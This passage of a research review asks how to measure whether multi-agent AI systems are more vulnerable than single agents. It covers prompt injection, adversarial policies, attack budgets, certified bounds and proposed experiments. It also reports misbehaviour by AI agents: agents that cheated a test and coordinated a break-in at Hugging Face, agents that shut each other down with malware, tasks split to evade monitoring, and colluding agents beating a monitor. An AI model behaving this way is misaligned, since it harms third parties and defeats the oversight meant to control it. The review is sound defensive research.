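More agents can also make a system safer if some of them check the others. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tested two such designs. In one, a guard agent inspects the main model's answer before the user sees it. In the other, a coordinator inspects the request first and refuses anything suspicious. The attack success rate fell from 30% to 0% with the guard and from 20% to 0% with the coordinator, with 50 attacks in each condition.

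A simple filter with fixed rules did just as well, lowering attack success from 30% to 0% in 100 attacks. The improvement therefore came from checking the text, which does not require a second agent. However, the filter's rules came from the same collection of attacks used to test it, and the tests included no attacks designed to get past the guards. The protected models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama 2 13B, were already old in 2025.

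Even with these limits, the study shows why the number of agents is a poor guide to risk. Adding a second agent gives an attacker little to exploit if that agent is a guard that can only block answers, but a great deal if it runs any code the first agent sends.

### Giving both sides the same computing budget

A group usually does more computation than a single agent, which can distort a comparison between them. Each time a model reads planted text, there is another chance that it will follow that text, so a group may fail more often just because it reads more. The fairest comparisons give the group and the single agent the same number of *tokens*, the pieces of text that models read and write.

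In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published in 2025, the researchers compare single agents with groups on ordinary tasks. They measure how well a group corrects factual errors:

error absorption = (single agent's error rate − group's error rate) / single agent's error rate

If a single agent makes errors in 20% of cases and a group in 15%, the group has reduced the error rate by a quarter. When several agents worked without exchanging messages, their error rate was 4.6% higher than a single agent's, which would raise a 20% rate to about 20.9%. The lack of communication kept errors from spreading but also prevented the agents from correcting one another.

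*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses that study as an example of a comparison with matched budgets and notes that adding agents brought small and sometimes negative returns when the single agent was already good. One explanation is that an orchestrator can read only a limited amount of text. If N agents each send m tokens and the orchestrator can read W, then Nm must not exceed W. An orchestrator that can read 100,000 tokens has room for 20 reports of 5,000 tokens each, and further reports crowd out useful information. One of Paul and Nandy's attacks, which succeeded 28% of the time, exploits the same limit by sending overlong messages that push out the orchestrator's instructions.

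These studies count mistakes that agents make when no one is attacking them. Agents that catch each other's mistakes may still pass on text that an attacker wrote to look reliable, so a low error rate does not imply that few attacks would succeed.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) examines what happens when many agents interact. One test gave 45 agents a shared message forum, according to *Notes on patterns and problems*, an outside reader's summary. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems, describes two more of Anthropic's results in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026).

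In the first, agents searched software for security flaws. For the same number of tokens, a coordinated group found about as many flaws as independent agents that each searched their own section of the code. Anderson warns that this may understate what coordination can do in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and can combine flaws from different parts of a system. Because these agents were searching for weaknesses in other software, the result helps show how dangerous a group is but not how easily an attacker could take control of one.

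In the second, Anthropic gave agents that shared a codebase conflicting goals, such as converting the code to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some used self-replicating malware. This harm requires at least two agents but no attacker.

### Does safe behaviour carry over from one agent to many?

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill used an unsanctioned message board, although each was supposed to work in its own closed-off environment. Some of them coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, reports in a summary with the same title (2026) that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat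 on the test, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheating.

OpenAI's researchers gave their own account at the Black Hat security conference. According to Anderson, they said that agents shared exploits with one another and that one agent reasoned it should carry on because its peers were doing so. This influence did not sway every agent, since a forum copy of the METR report quotes one that called the activity malicious and took no part.

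In this incident, the agents were the attackers and Hugging Face was the victim. No outsider was trying to corrupt the agents within a known budget, so the incident does not measure an attack on a group. The same agents were also not run on the same test without the message board, so the board's contribution is unknown.

It is instead evidence about whether tests of one agent predict how a group will behave. Suppose one agent in a thousand would find a way to cheat if it worked alone (the figure is invented). Among 1,200 isolated agents, one or two would probably find it. If the agents share a message board, all 1,200 can use the method. A developer who tested a few agents separately would probably see no cheating.

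Anderson agrees with Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that agents that are each safe can form an unsafe group, and that the group may have a dangerous ability no member has. His clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents, which carried them out. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the combined effect.

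The hackers could have done much the same with one model in many separate conversations. The safeguards failed because no single conversation contained the whole plan. Similarly, the code-running agent in Chang and colleagues' experiment had the program but not the email that asked for it. Groups of agents routinely split information this way, but a designer can reduce the problem by having the system pass along the origin and purpose of each request.

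Anderson also cites research that does not depend on a single incident. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that a group of agents can fail to accept human correction even when each agent accepts it. Makins and colleagues show that monitoring agents one at a time fails when a task is divided among them. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same underlying model acting alone. That comparison comes closest to testing Anderson's claim, but it did not involve an attacker.

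Anderson is cautious about drawing conclusions from the July incident. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and he did not know how much safety training they had received. He also notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have brought together agents that were already misbehaving rather than corrupting well-behaved ones. He adds that Papadopoulos and colleagues found in 2026 that the spread of bad behaviour between agents was easy to prevent for now, although their experiments may not have reproduced the ideas that spread most readily in a real group.

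## What number would express the added vulnerability?

A simple measure is the share of its performance that a group of agents loses under attack, minus the share that a single agent loses on the same task against an equally powerful attacker. This measure is this report's proposal rather than an established standard, though its parts come from published work. The result means little if the attackers' budgets differ or if one system faces a weaker attack than the other.

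### Normalised loss

A fall of 30 points may be trivial in one task and a disaster in another. *Normalised loss* therefore expresses the fall as a share of the largest fall possible:

L = (clean return − attacked return) / (clean return − worst possible return)

The clean return is what the system earns without an attack. L is 0 if the attack does nothing and 1 if it pushes the system down to the worst result the task allows. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) uses the same formula to compare agents across Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, slight image-compression errors on the screen reduced an agent's score from about 21 to −19.4, which gives an L of about 0.96.

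The worst possible return is often unknown, and the value assumed for it changes the calculated loss. In the landmark task that Han and colleagues attacked, the MADDPG team's return fell from about −389 to −538. The loss is 0.24 if the worst possible return is −1,000, but only 0.09 if it is −2,000. Two systems doing the same task should therefore be measured against the same worst possible return, and that value should come from the task itself rather than from the worst result observed.

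A shared floor does not remove the effect of different clean returns. Suppose the floor is 0, a single agent falls from 100 to 70, and a team falls from 50 to 40. The team's loss is 0.20 and the single agent's is 0.30, yet the single agent does far better under attack. Researchers should therefore publish the returns as well as the losses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) similarly ask for a system's accuracy without an attack in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences.

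The formula also works for win rates. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner won 53% of games against a normal blocker and 14% against the trained attacker, so the loss is (53 − 14)/53, or 0.74.

### The difference and its two parts

The added vulnerability is the team's normalised loss minus the single agent's, at the same attack budget. In this invented example, both systems have a clean return of 100 and a floor of 0:

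| System and attack | Return under attack | Normalised loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, attacked through its sensors and motors | 70 | 0.30 |
| Team, attacked in the same ways | 60 | 0.40 |
| Team, attacked in the same ways and through its messages | 45 | 0.55 |

The added vulnerability is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. Of this, 0.10 arises because the team loses more to attacks that both systems face, and 0.15 comes from attacks through a channel that only the team has. Altered messages and malicious messages, two categories in the classification by Standen and colleagues, would usually count towards the 0.15.

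The 0.15 measures the damage that altering messages adds when the attacker can already falsify sensor readings. An attacker who could only alter messages might reduce the team's return to 65, but much of that damage might overlap with what false sensor readings already cause. An attacker who can do both also has to divide the same budget between more targets.

The part due to new channels can't be negative if researchers have found the best possible attacks, because an attacker with access to messages can always leave them alone. A negative figure would mean that the search for attacks had failed. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports a failure of this kind in poker. A standard program for exploiting other players did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also make large bets, although the second version could have played like the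 first.

The total added vulnerability can be negative. In the earlier example of the four-legged robot with a message cable, the worst false sensor value caused a loss of 0.50 with one policy and 0.20 with four. If the attacker can change one number per step and gains nothing by sometimes changing a message instead of a sensor value, the total is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, and the part due to the new channel is zero.

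The crawler experiment by Gagliardi and Seminara is one of the few that provide real data for this calculation. With a standstill as the floor, a randomly chosen faulty sucker caused a loss of about 0.20 with 12 controllers and less than 0.10 with one, a difference of a little over 0.10. This difference measures tolerance of random faults, not of attacks.

### The defence gap

The *defence gap* is the amount by which a defence reduces the single agent's loss, minus the amount by which it reduces the team's. Suppose a defence cuts the single agent's loss from 0.30 to 0.10 and the team's from 0.55 to 0.45. The reductions are 0.20 and 0.10, so the gap is 0.10. The added vulnerability grows by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.35, even though both systems are safer.

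Subtracting can give a different answer from comparing proportions. Suppose a defence cuts a single agent's loss from 0.30 to 0.15 and a team's from 0.60 to 0.40. The single agent's reduction minus the team's is −0.05, because the team's loss falls by more, but the team keeps two-thirds of its original loss while the single agent keeps half. Both comparisons are valid, so researchers should publish all four losses.

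A defence can also appear to work because it lowers the system's performance. Suppose a defence lowers an agent's clean return from 100 to 60 and its attacked return from 70 to 54. Its normalised loss falls from 0.30 to 0.10, although the agent does worse both with and without an attack. Measuring both losses from the original clean return avoids this problem, because the loss then rises from 0.30 to 0.46.

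The attacker must also be able to respond to each defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Measuring a defence gap therefore takes four separate searches for attacks, since each of the two systems must be attacked both with and without the defence.

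### Giving both attackers the same budget

Researchers often measure the change in a false observation by its L2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its numbers. If an attacker can change each agent's observation by up to 0.1, the total change across a team of four agents can reach √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. Across 100 agents, it can reach 1.0.

It is unfair to compare a team whose attacker has a budget of 0.2 with a single agent whose attacker has only 0.1. If both systems are equally fragile and lose 1.5 times the size of the attacker's change, the team loses 0.30 and the single agent loses 0.15 solely because the budgets differ.

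A fair test permits the same changes in both cases, for example up to 0.1 for each leg's readings, whether one policy or four receive them. Raising the single agent's limit to 0.2 does not quite achieve this, because the attacker could then put the entire change into one leg's readings, which the attacker of the team may not do.

Andam and colleagues limit how much an attacker can change any single number that an agent observes, and that limit stays the same however many agents there are. But four agents may each hold a copy of a reading that a single controller holds only once, which gives the attacker more numbers to change. Researchers then have to decide whether the extra copies are part of the team's design, and so a real weakness, or only a result of how the test was set up.

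The effect of an attack budget also depends on when the attacker can use it. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a budget for the whole run, which an attacker can save for the most important steps, from one that refills at each step and cannot be saved. Each attacker has its own budget, and the amount needed to deceive a victim can differ by attacker and victim. In one test, an attacker had 10 units for five steps and needed 1 unit to deceive either of two victims. That was enough to attack both at every step, so the budget may hardly have restricted the attacker.

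Measuring at a single attack budget can also make the added vulnerability look larger or smaller than it usually is. With no budget, neither system loses any performance, and with an unlimited budget, the attacker can usually reduce both to their lowest possible performance. The difference is zero in both cases, however large it is at budgets in between. Zhou and Liu's results for eight marines, for example, depended heavily on whether the attacker deceived one unit per step or two. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against its budget. Plotting one curve for each system would show whether the team is more vulnerable throughout the range or only over part of it.

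### More entry points or more interaction?

Studies of language-model agents usually report the attack success rate. This rate equals normalised loss if the system scores 1 when the attacker fails and 0 when the attacker succeeds, and if the attacker's goal never occurs without an attack. However, the rate can rise just because a system has more places to attack.

Suppose a single agent reads one outside document, and instructions planted in it succeed 10% of the time. In a group of five, each agent reads a different document. The attacker plants instructions in all five and needs only one to work. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

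The group's rate is four times the single agent's even though its agents have not interacted. If researchers observed a rate of 60% for the group, it would be 50 percentage points worse than the single agent. The number of entry points would explain 31 of those percentage points, and a single agent that read all five documents would have just as many entry points. Only the remaining 19 percentage points would suggest that interaction made things worse.

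Independence is a strong assumption, particularly when all the agents run the same model and tend to be vulnerable to the same text. Without interaction, the expected rate would be 10% if the five attempts always succeeded or failed together, and 50% if no two ever succeeded together. An observed rate of 30% would therefore suggest interaction in the first case, but only a rate above 50% would show it regardless of how the attempts are related. A better baseline is the measured rate at which at least one of the five attacks succeeds when the agents can't exchange messages.

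The same formula applies when an attacker tries repeatedly against one system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use it to criticise a comparison of two methods for making a model answer harmful requests. One method succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Likewise, an attacker who can probe a group more often than a single agent has more chances to succeed against the group.

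Researchers should calculate the baseline for each attack goal and then take the average, because the same average success rate for one try can lead to different rates over several. An average of 10% rises to 41% after five independent tries if every goal succeeds one time in ten, but stays at 10% if one goal in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed how randomly a model chose its words. The average success of a single try hardly changed over most of the range, but success within 49 tries rose because more of the requests now had some chance of working.

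Scoring mistakes can also create a difference. Many studies use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more real successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. A judge could well make different mistakes on a group's long exchange of messages than on one agent's output. Researchers can correct for this by checking a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each system.

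### Exploitability

Game theorists use *exploitability* to measure how badly a player can do against its worst opponent. *ApproxED* (2023) describes it as how much players can gain when each changes its strategy while the others keep theirs. For two-player games with strictly opposed rewards, Timbers and colleagues take the value of the game, which is what a player can guarantee itself with perfect play, and subtract what the player gets against the opponent that does best against it. They then average this shortfall over the two players.

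Normalised loss measures the drop from the return the system normally earns when the attacker has a stated budget, whereas exploitability measures the shortfall from perfect play when the opponent can make any legal move. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one hidden flaw is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since the best opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn to beat a program. This would distinguish KataGo, which took a great deal of computing power to defeat, from a program that anyone can beat.

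Exploitability is also a poor measure of a cooperating team's vulnerability, because it measures only what a player could gain by deviating, and an attacker may be willing to make everyone lose. For example, two robots that always keep left in a corridor are in equilibrium, so their exploitability is zero, but an attacker who takes over one of them can make them collide.

### Why the difference can have the wrong sign

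Apart from sampling error, the worst possible attack on a system causes at least as much loss as the best attack researchers find, so the measured loss may understate the danger. The measured difference between two systems, however, can be too high or too low. Suppose the worst possible attacks cause losses of 0.50 for a single agent and 0.40 for a team, so the true added vulnerability is −0.10. If researchers only find attacks that cause losses of 0.30 for the single agent and 0.38 for the team, the measured added vulnerability is +0.08, and the team appears more vulnerable when it is actually safer.

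Poker provides real figures because the true exploitability of some very simple players is known. In a version with limited bet sizes, it is 1.50 for a player that always folds and 2.33 for one that always calls, a difference of 0.83. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that found the full 1.50 against the first player but only 1.61 against the second, missing about a third of the true value and reducing the measured difference to 0.11. The older poker program did better against the player that always calls, finding 99% of the value, but it found only 65% against a player that moves at random, where the trained attacker found 99%.

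Which system looks safer can depend on the attack. Korkmaz compared ordinary Atari agents with agents that other researchers had trained to resist false observations. In BankHeist, blurring the screen caused a loss of 0.98 for an ordinary agent and almost none for an agent with Zhang and colleagues' defence. Under a wide range of brightness changes, however, an agent trained to resist attacks lost almost all of its performance, while an ordinary one was hardly affected.

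Lu and colleagues show that the attacker's skill can matter a lot even when the budget is fixed. When they set one budget for the whole run, the best attack left the victims with about 51% of their normal reward, while a random attack left them with about 84%. Two identical systems would therefore seem to differ by about 33 percentage points if one faced the best attack and the other a random one.

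Weak tests of this kind are common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences of language models. The original tests of most of these 12 found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

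For a fair comparison, researchers should put the same effort into attacking both systems, including the time people spend adapting the attack, even if the resulting attacks look quite different. Running the same attack program on both is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences and that each attack needed careful adjustment to its target. A method developed for single agents may work badly on a team, making the team seem safer than it is.

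Published guidance suggests several ways to catch a weak attack:

- Doubling the length of the search should not make the attack noticeably better. If it does, Carlini and colleagues would say that the search has not converged.
- A larger budget should do more damage, and random noise should do less than a chosen attack.
- The attack should find a weakness that researchers have put there on purpose. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes running an attack on a deliberately vulnerable version of a defence. If the attack fails there, its failure against the real defence means little.
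- Researchers should run several different attacks and use the most damaging one for each input, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends, instead of the one that does best on average.

For agents, the last check would mean choosing the worst attack for each starting situation. Returns vary from run to run, so the lowest of several results will partly reflect bad luck. Researchers can avoid exaggerating the loss by repeating the chosen attack and counting only the new runs.

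### Adding a limit from the other side

None of these checks can prove that a better attack does not exist. A certified bound can, within its stated budget, because it gives a loss that no permitted attack can exceed. With a lower limit from attacks and an upper limit from a certificate for each system, researchers can calculate a range for the added vulnerability:

lowest value = loss found for the team − certified limit for the single agent

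highest value = certified limit for the team − loss found for the single agent

Suppose attacks cause losses of 0.30 for the single agent and 0.55 for the team, and certificates guarantee losses of at most 0.45 and 0.80, respectively. The added vulnerability is then between 0.10 and 0.50, so the team is more vulnerable. If the single agent's certificate only guarantees a loss of at most 0.70, the range is −0.15 to 0.50 and the sign is unknown. To show that a team is more vulnerable, researchers therefore need a strong attack on the team and a tight certificate for the single agent, but not a certificate for the team.

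*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that works for both single-agent and multi-agent systems. It adds random noise to each agent's observation many times and has the agent take the action it chooses most often. The more often the agent chooses that action, the larger the change to its observation that provably cannot alter the choice. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and an agent chooses one action at least 90% of the time and any other at most 10%, no change with an L2 norm below about 0.128 can alter its choice. The team's limit is that of its least robust agent. The method then searches through the possible consequences of changed actions to find a guaranteed minimum return for the team.

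Certificates are also biased against teams. Each one is based on a sample of noisy observations and has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 1% per agent, the chance of at least one mistake among four agents can be as high as 4% at every step. Bringing it back to 1% requires stronger evidence for each agent, which means taking more samples or accepting a smaller certified limit. Mu and colleagues reduce the problem by accounting for how much each agent matters to the team's reward, since a changed action sometimes doesn't affect it.

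The certificate also applies only to agents that act by this majority rule, so the attacks in the comparison must target those same agents. It covers false observations, so it could narrow the range for attacks that both systems face. The part due to messages would need a separate certificate.

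## Which experiments would settle the question?

Four experiments would settle most of the dispute, and researchers could build much of what they need from existing software. Sceptics think an attack on several agents is a single-agent attack in another form, while proponents think having several agents adds vulnerability, so the two sides should expect different results from each experiment below. Each experiment measures normalised loss or attack success rate at a matched attack budget.

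### One robot under one, two or four policies

The first experiment uses Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with two motors in each leg. The researchers vary four things:

- **Policies:** one policy sets all eight motors, two set two legs each, or four set one leg each.
- **View:** each motor command can depend on every sensor reading (full) or only on readings from the same leg (local).
- **Messages:** the parts that control the legs exchange a few numbers at each step, or none.
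- **Attack:** none, random noise, false sensor readings, altered motor commands or, where there are messages, altered messages.

The experiment compares 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of robot, all with the same body, task, reward, total network size and amount of training. After training, each robot stops learning, and a separate attacker trains against it.

Engineers can give a single policy a local view by removing connections inside its network, so that each leg's commands depend only on that leg's readings. The "messages" are then numbers passing between parts of one network. A real attacker might never reach them, but the experiment should let the attacker alter them. If altering them does as much damage as altering messages between four policies, the weakness comes from exposing the signals rather than from dividing control.

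Crossing the factors means testing every combination, which separates the number of policies from what each one sees. Suppose false sensor readings cause these normalised losses (the figures are invented):

| | Full view | Local view |
|---|---|---|
| One policy | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Four policies | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The whole table shows that dividing control increased the loss by 0.02 and narrowing the view reduced it by 0.15. A study that compared only the usual designs, one policy with a full view and four with local views, would find losses of 0.40 and 0.27 and might wrongly conclude that dividing control made the robot safer.

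The piano-playing comparison by Xu and colleagues has this problem. The single policy observed all 88 keys, each agent in the two-agent system observed 49, and each agent in the four-agent system observed 27 or 32, so each controller observed less of the keyboard as the number of controllers grew. Zhao and colleagues point out a related problem in an earlier study of a robot hand, where the separate controllers could observe their neighbours' actions. That information helps a controller adapt when a neighbour fails.

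Sceptics should predict that the number of policies makes no difference if the view and the signals the attacker can reach are the same. Proponents should predict that the loss will still be greater with four policies than with one, and that the gap will be larger when the policies exchange messages. All the robots should draw their motor commands independently, because a single policy that coordinates its random choices across robots has an extra defence. An additional test could allow this coordination to measure how much it matters.

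Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the set of tasks introduced in *FACMAC*, already divides Ant's joints among several agents. *Sim2O* (2026) still uses it, splitting Ant among four or eight agents. A setting controls how many neighbouring agents each agent can observe, but the same setting can give an agent more or less of the robot to see, depending on how many agents share it. *Sim2O* sets it to one neighbour for every robot. According to *MA2QL* (2022), this gives two agents a full view of HalfCheetah, a running robot with six joints. If six agents control the same robot, each sees only part of it. Researchers should therefore specify which body parts each agent can observe.

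Experiments in Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite could test whether the result holds for another machine. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its lifting task, which is divided among two, four or eight agents. There is also an original single-agent version.

Researchers would have to add the message channel and the attackers to both benchmarks. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) is a starting point because it attacks an Ant robot controlled by four policies. One of its attacks trains a single team member to minimise the team's reward while the others keep their policies. Another steers the robot towards a chosen bad state, such as having a height of zero. The paper attacked only teams, so the same attacks still need to be tested on a single policy.

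### An opponent, its recording and a disturbance

The second experiment tests whether an adversarial policy needs to react to its victim. You Shall Not Pass suits this well, because the attack on the runner worked almost entirely through what the runner saw. The same frozen runner faces four things:

| What the runner faces | Optimised against the runner? | Reacts during the game? |
|---|---|---|
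| The trained attacker | Yes | Yes |
| A recording of the trained attacker | Yes | No |
| A schedule of false opponent positions, with no agent behind it | Yes | No |
| A recording of a normal blocker | No | No |

The difference between the runner's results against the live attacker and against a recording of that attacker measures how much the attacker's reactions to the runner matter. Testing the runner against a recording of the normal blocker shows whether it fails against any opponent that doesn't react to it.

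The replay should reproduce the attacker's joint positions rather than its motor commands, since the same commands would produce different movements after a collision. It must also run in new games, because with the same starting positions and random choices it would repeat the original game. The runner's policy is partly random, so new random draws are enough to change the game. Researchers should choose recordings at random, because using only games that the attacker won would exaggerate the recordings' strength.

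For the schedule, an optimiser chooses in advance what the runner will see of its opponent's joints at each step, within the range that a real body could reach. The optimiser gets the same amount of computing as the trained attacker. Every recording is one possible schedule, so if the search finds no schedule that does at least as much damage as the best recording, it was too weak.

Sceptics should predict that the recording and the schedule do nearly as well as the live attacker, which won 86% of games, while proponents should predict that both do much worse. Reacting would account for only six percentage points of the live attacker's win rate if the recording won 80% of games, but for 66 points if it won 20%.

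Even in the second case, a sceptic could say that a disturbance can also follow a rule for reacting. The experiment should therefore also test whether training against disturbances protects the runner from opponents. Researchers make four copies of the runner and give each the same amount of extra training, one against normal blockers, one against random disturbances, one against optimised disturbances and one against trained attackers. They then train a new attacker and a new disturbance against each copy.

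Gleave and colleagues cite earlier training methods in which an adversary pushes the robot or changes the friction. If the sceptics are right, training against optimised disturbances should protect the runner from new attackers about as well as training against attackers does. If the proponents are right, training against disturbances should mainly protect against disturbances. The two sides would first have to agree on which disturbances are permitted, because allowing everything an opponent could do would favour the sceptics.

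Gleave and colleagues have released their code, and the original victims are available. A replay mode is still missing, and more victims are needed because there is only one trained runner. Training an attacker takes about eight hours on four processor cores, and training a new victim at the same speed would take 11 to 23 days. Xu and colleagues describe two task collections that could supply disturbances. RRLS includes external forces and uncertain physics, and Robust-Gymnasium can disrupt observations, actions, rewards and the environment.

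### Victims that keep learning

The third experiment uses identical copies of one trained victim. Some stay frozen and the others keep learning, so both groups start with equal skill.

| Victim | Peer | What this condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Normal | Performance without an attack |
| Frozen | Fixed attacker | The ordinary loss |
| Learning | Normal | Changes caused by further training alone |
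| Learning | The same fixed attacker | Whether learning reduces the harm or adds to it |
| Learning | An attacker that learns from this victim | Harm from a peer that adapts to the learner |
| Learning | A replay of that attacker's successive policies | Harm from a peer that changes without adapting to this learner |

The last condition is a replay control for learning. Researchers save the attacker's policy after each update, then present the saved policies in the same order to a new copy of the victim. Both victims face an attacker that changes equally fast, but only the original victim's learning affects how the attacker changes. Each saved policy can still react to the new victim within a game.

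At regular intervals, researchers copy the learning victim, freeze the copy and test it with a normal peer and with a newly trained attacker. Halfway through the experiment, a normal peer replaces the attacker. The main outcomes are the loss at that point and how much of it remains at the end. The attack budget should limit the number of rounds in which the attacker acts and how far its behaviour departs from a normal peer's.

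Sceptics should predict that the replayed policies do as much harm as the adapting attacker, because either way the victim faces a changing environment. Proponents should predict that the adapting attacker does more harm and that more of the harm remains after it leaves.

The task should have a good and a bad equilibrium, as in the example of two robots that can lift a crate together or work alone. Researchers could jam the robots for a while, then compare three setups: two robots that learn separately, one that learns with a fixed partner, and a single controller that learns to move both. If only the two separate learners stay stuck in the bad equilibrium after the jamming ends, the harm comes from their learning separately. If the single controller gets stuck just as often, the sceptics have the better explanation.

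This experiment needs the most new software. Gleave's code trains attackers against frozen victims, and the two sides took turns learning in the nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo.

### One language-model agent or a group with the same tools

The fourth experiment gives one agent all the tools for a set of tasks, or divides the tools among sub-agents under an orchestrator. MultiAgentDojo, built by Peters-Gill and colleagues, already provides the tasks and the division. For office work, for example, an email agent has nine tools, a calendar agent seven and a file agent eight. The same planted text appears in the same places under five arrangements:

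| Arrangement | Sole agent or orchestrator | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent alone | Strong model | None |
| Weak agent alone | Weak model | None |
| All-strong group | Strong model | Strong model |
| Mixed group | Strong model | Weak model |
| All-strong group with shared history | Strong model | Strong model, and each sub-agent sees the whole conversation |

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) shows why the experiment has to test the weak agent alone as well. An orchestrator had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read documents for it. Forged notes in the documents misled the group on 20 of 180 facts, which the paper describes as a failure that appears only in the multi-agent system. But Haiku alone accepted the forged notes on 22 of the same 180 facts. The group's failures therefore seem to come from a weakness Haiku already had on its own, although with so few facts the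 true difference could be several percentage points in either direction.

*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of groups of agents, gives better evidence of greater loss because it uses the same model in both setups. The attack success rate was 17% when Qwen3-235B worked alone and 36% when it worked in a group around an orchestrator, an increase of 19 percentage points with an uncertainty interval of 7 to 31. To show that interaction caused the increase, researchers would also need to match the number of tokens and the number of times a model reads the planted text in both setups.

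To match tokens, researchers must decide which ones to count. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) counts only the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, leaving out prompts and final answers. That suits a test of reasoning, but in a security test the planted text arrives in the prompts, so researchers should match the tokens that models read as well as those they write.

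The token budget can also change the result. *PACE* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Tran and Kiela on questions that require several steps of reasoning. With 100 thinking tokens, a group of debating agents scored 0.077 higher than a single agent, but this budget was so small that it cut off the reasoning of both. With 500 tokens the single agent led by 0.012, and with 1,000 to 10,000 it led by 0.023 to 0.035. A security experiment should therefore use several budgets.

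Giving the single agent and the group the same number of tokens doesn't guarantee equal exposure to the attack, so researchers should add a condition in which the single agent reads the planted text as many times as the group does.

The attacker's goal must also be achievable in every system compared. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) compared four systems, from a lone database agent to an orchestrator with several sub-agents. The two smallest could not send messages, so the study changed the attacker's goal in those two from sending private data out to copying it into a public database. Claude Sonnet 4 was more vulnerable to the copying attack. Differences between the small and large systems could therefore come from the goal as well as the number of agents.

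Sceptics should predict that the all-strong group fails as often as the strong agent alone, and the mixed group as often as the weak agent alone. Proponents should predict that the all-strong group fails more often than the strong agent alone, even with equal tokens and exposure. Paul and Nandy, for example, argue that one poisoned tool result can compromise a whole chain of agents, which cannot happen with a single model.

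If sharing the history removes the difference, the cause is probably that each agent normally sees only part of the conversation. The two sides should decide in advance whether that result would count as a multi-agent vulnerability, because a sceptic could call it an effect of missing information, while a proponent could answer that groups normally divide information.

To look for a defence gap, researchers would repeat the experiment with a defence in place and include attackers who work together. In one of *ORBIT*'s tests, a monitor cut a single compromised agent's success rate from 72% to 12%, but a colluding pair succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor.

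MultiAgentDojo has no token limits, no groups that mix models, and no attacks that adapt to each arrangement. Its attacks are also too weak for some models. A group of GPT-5.5 agents resisted all of them, so testing a single GPT-5.5 agent with the same attacks could not show that the group is more vulnerable.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The systems should perform about equally well before anyone attacks them. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of prompt injection against robots, however, a single agent completed the first task 70% of the time without an attack, while a multi-agent system completed it 40% of the time. The 40% figure comes from only five runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The paper presents these figures as reference points rather than firm estimates.

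Similar averages do not establish equal performance. Average performance on AgentDojo and MultiAgentDojo differs by only 0.7 percentage points across five models. But with 97 tasks, the difference for any one model is uncertain by roughly 9 to 13 points in either direction if the two sets of runs are independent. Researchers should choose the largest difference they would accept, say three points, and run enough tasks to rule out anything larger.

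For robots, researchers could stop training each system once it reaches a return set in advance for all of them. This might leave the better design only partly trained, so they should also compare the systems after equal training. Equal performance is a realistic aim in some tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that performance hardly changed over a wide range of views in two simulated team tasks.

Each attacker should also get the same amount of computation, including what is used to choose its settings. Gleave and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings on two games, then trained five attackers against each victim and kept the best. Researchers should run a similar search for each system instead of reusing settings chosen against a single policy.

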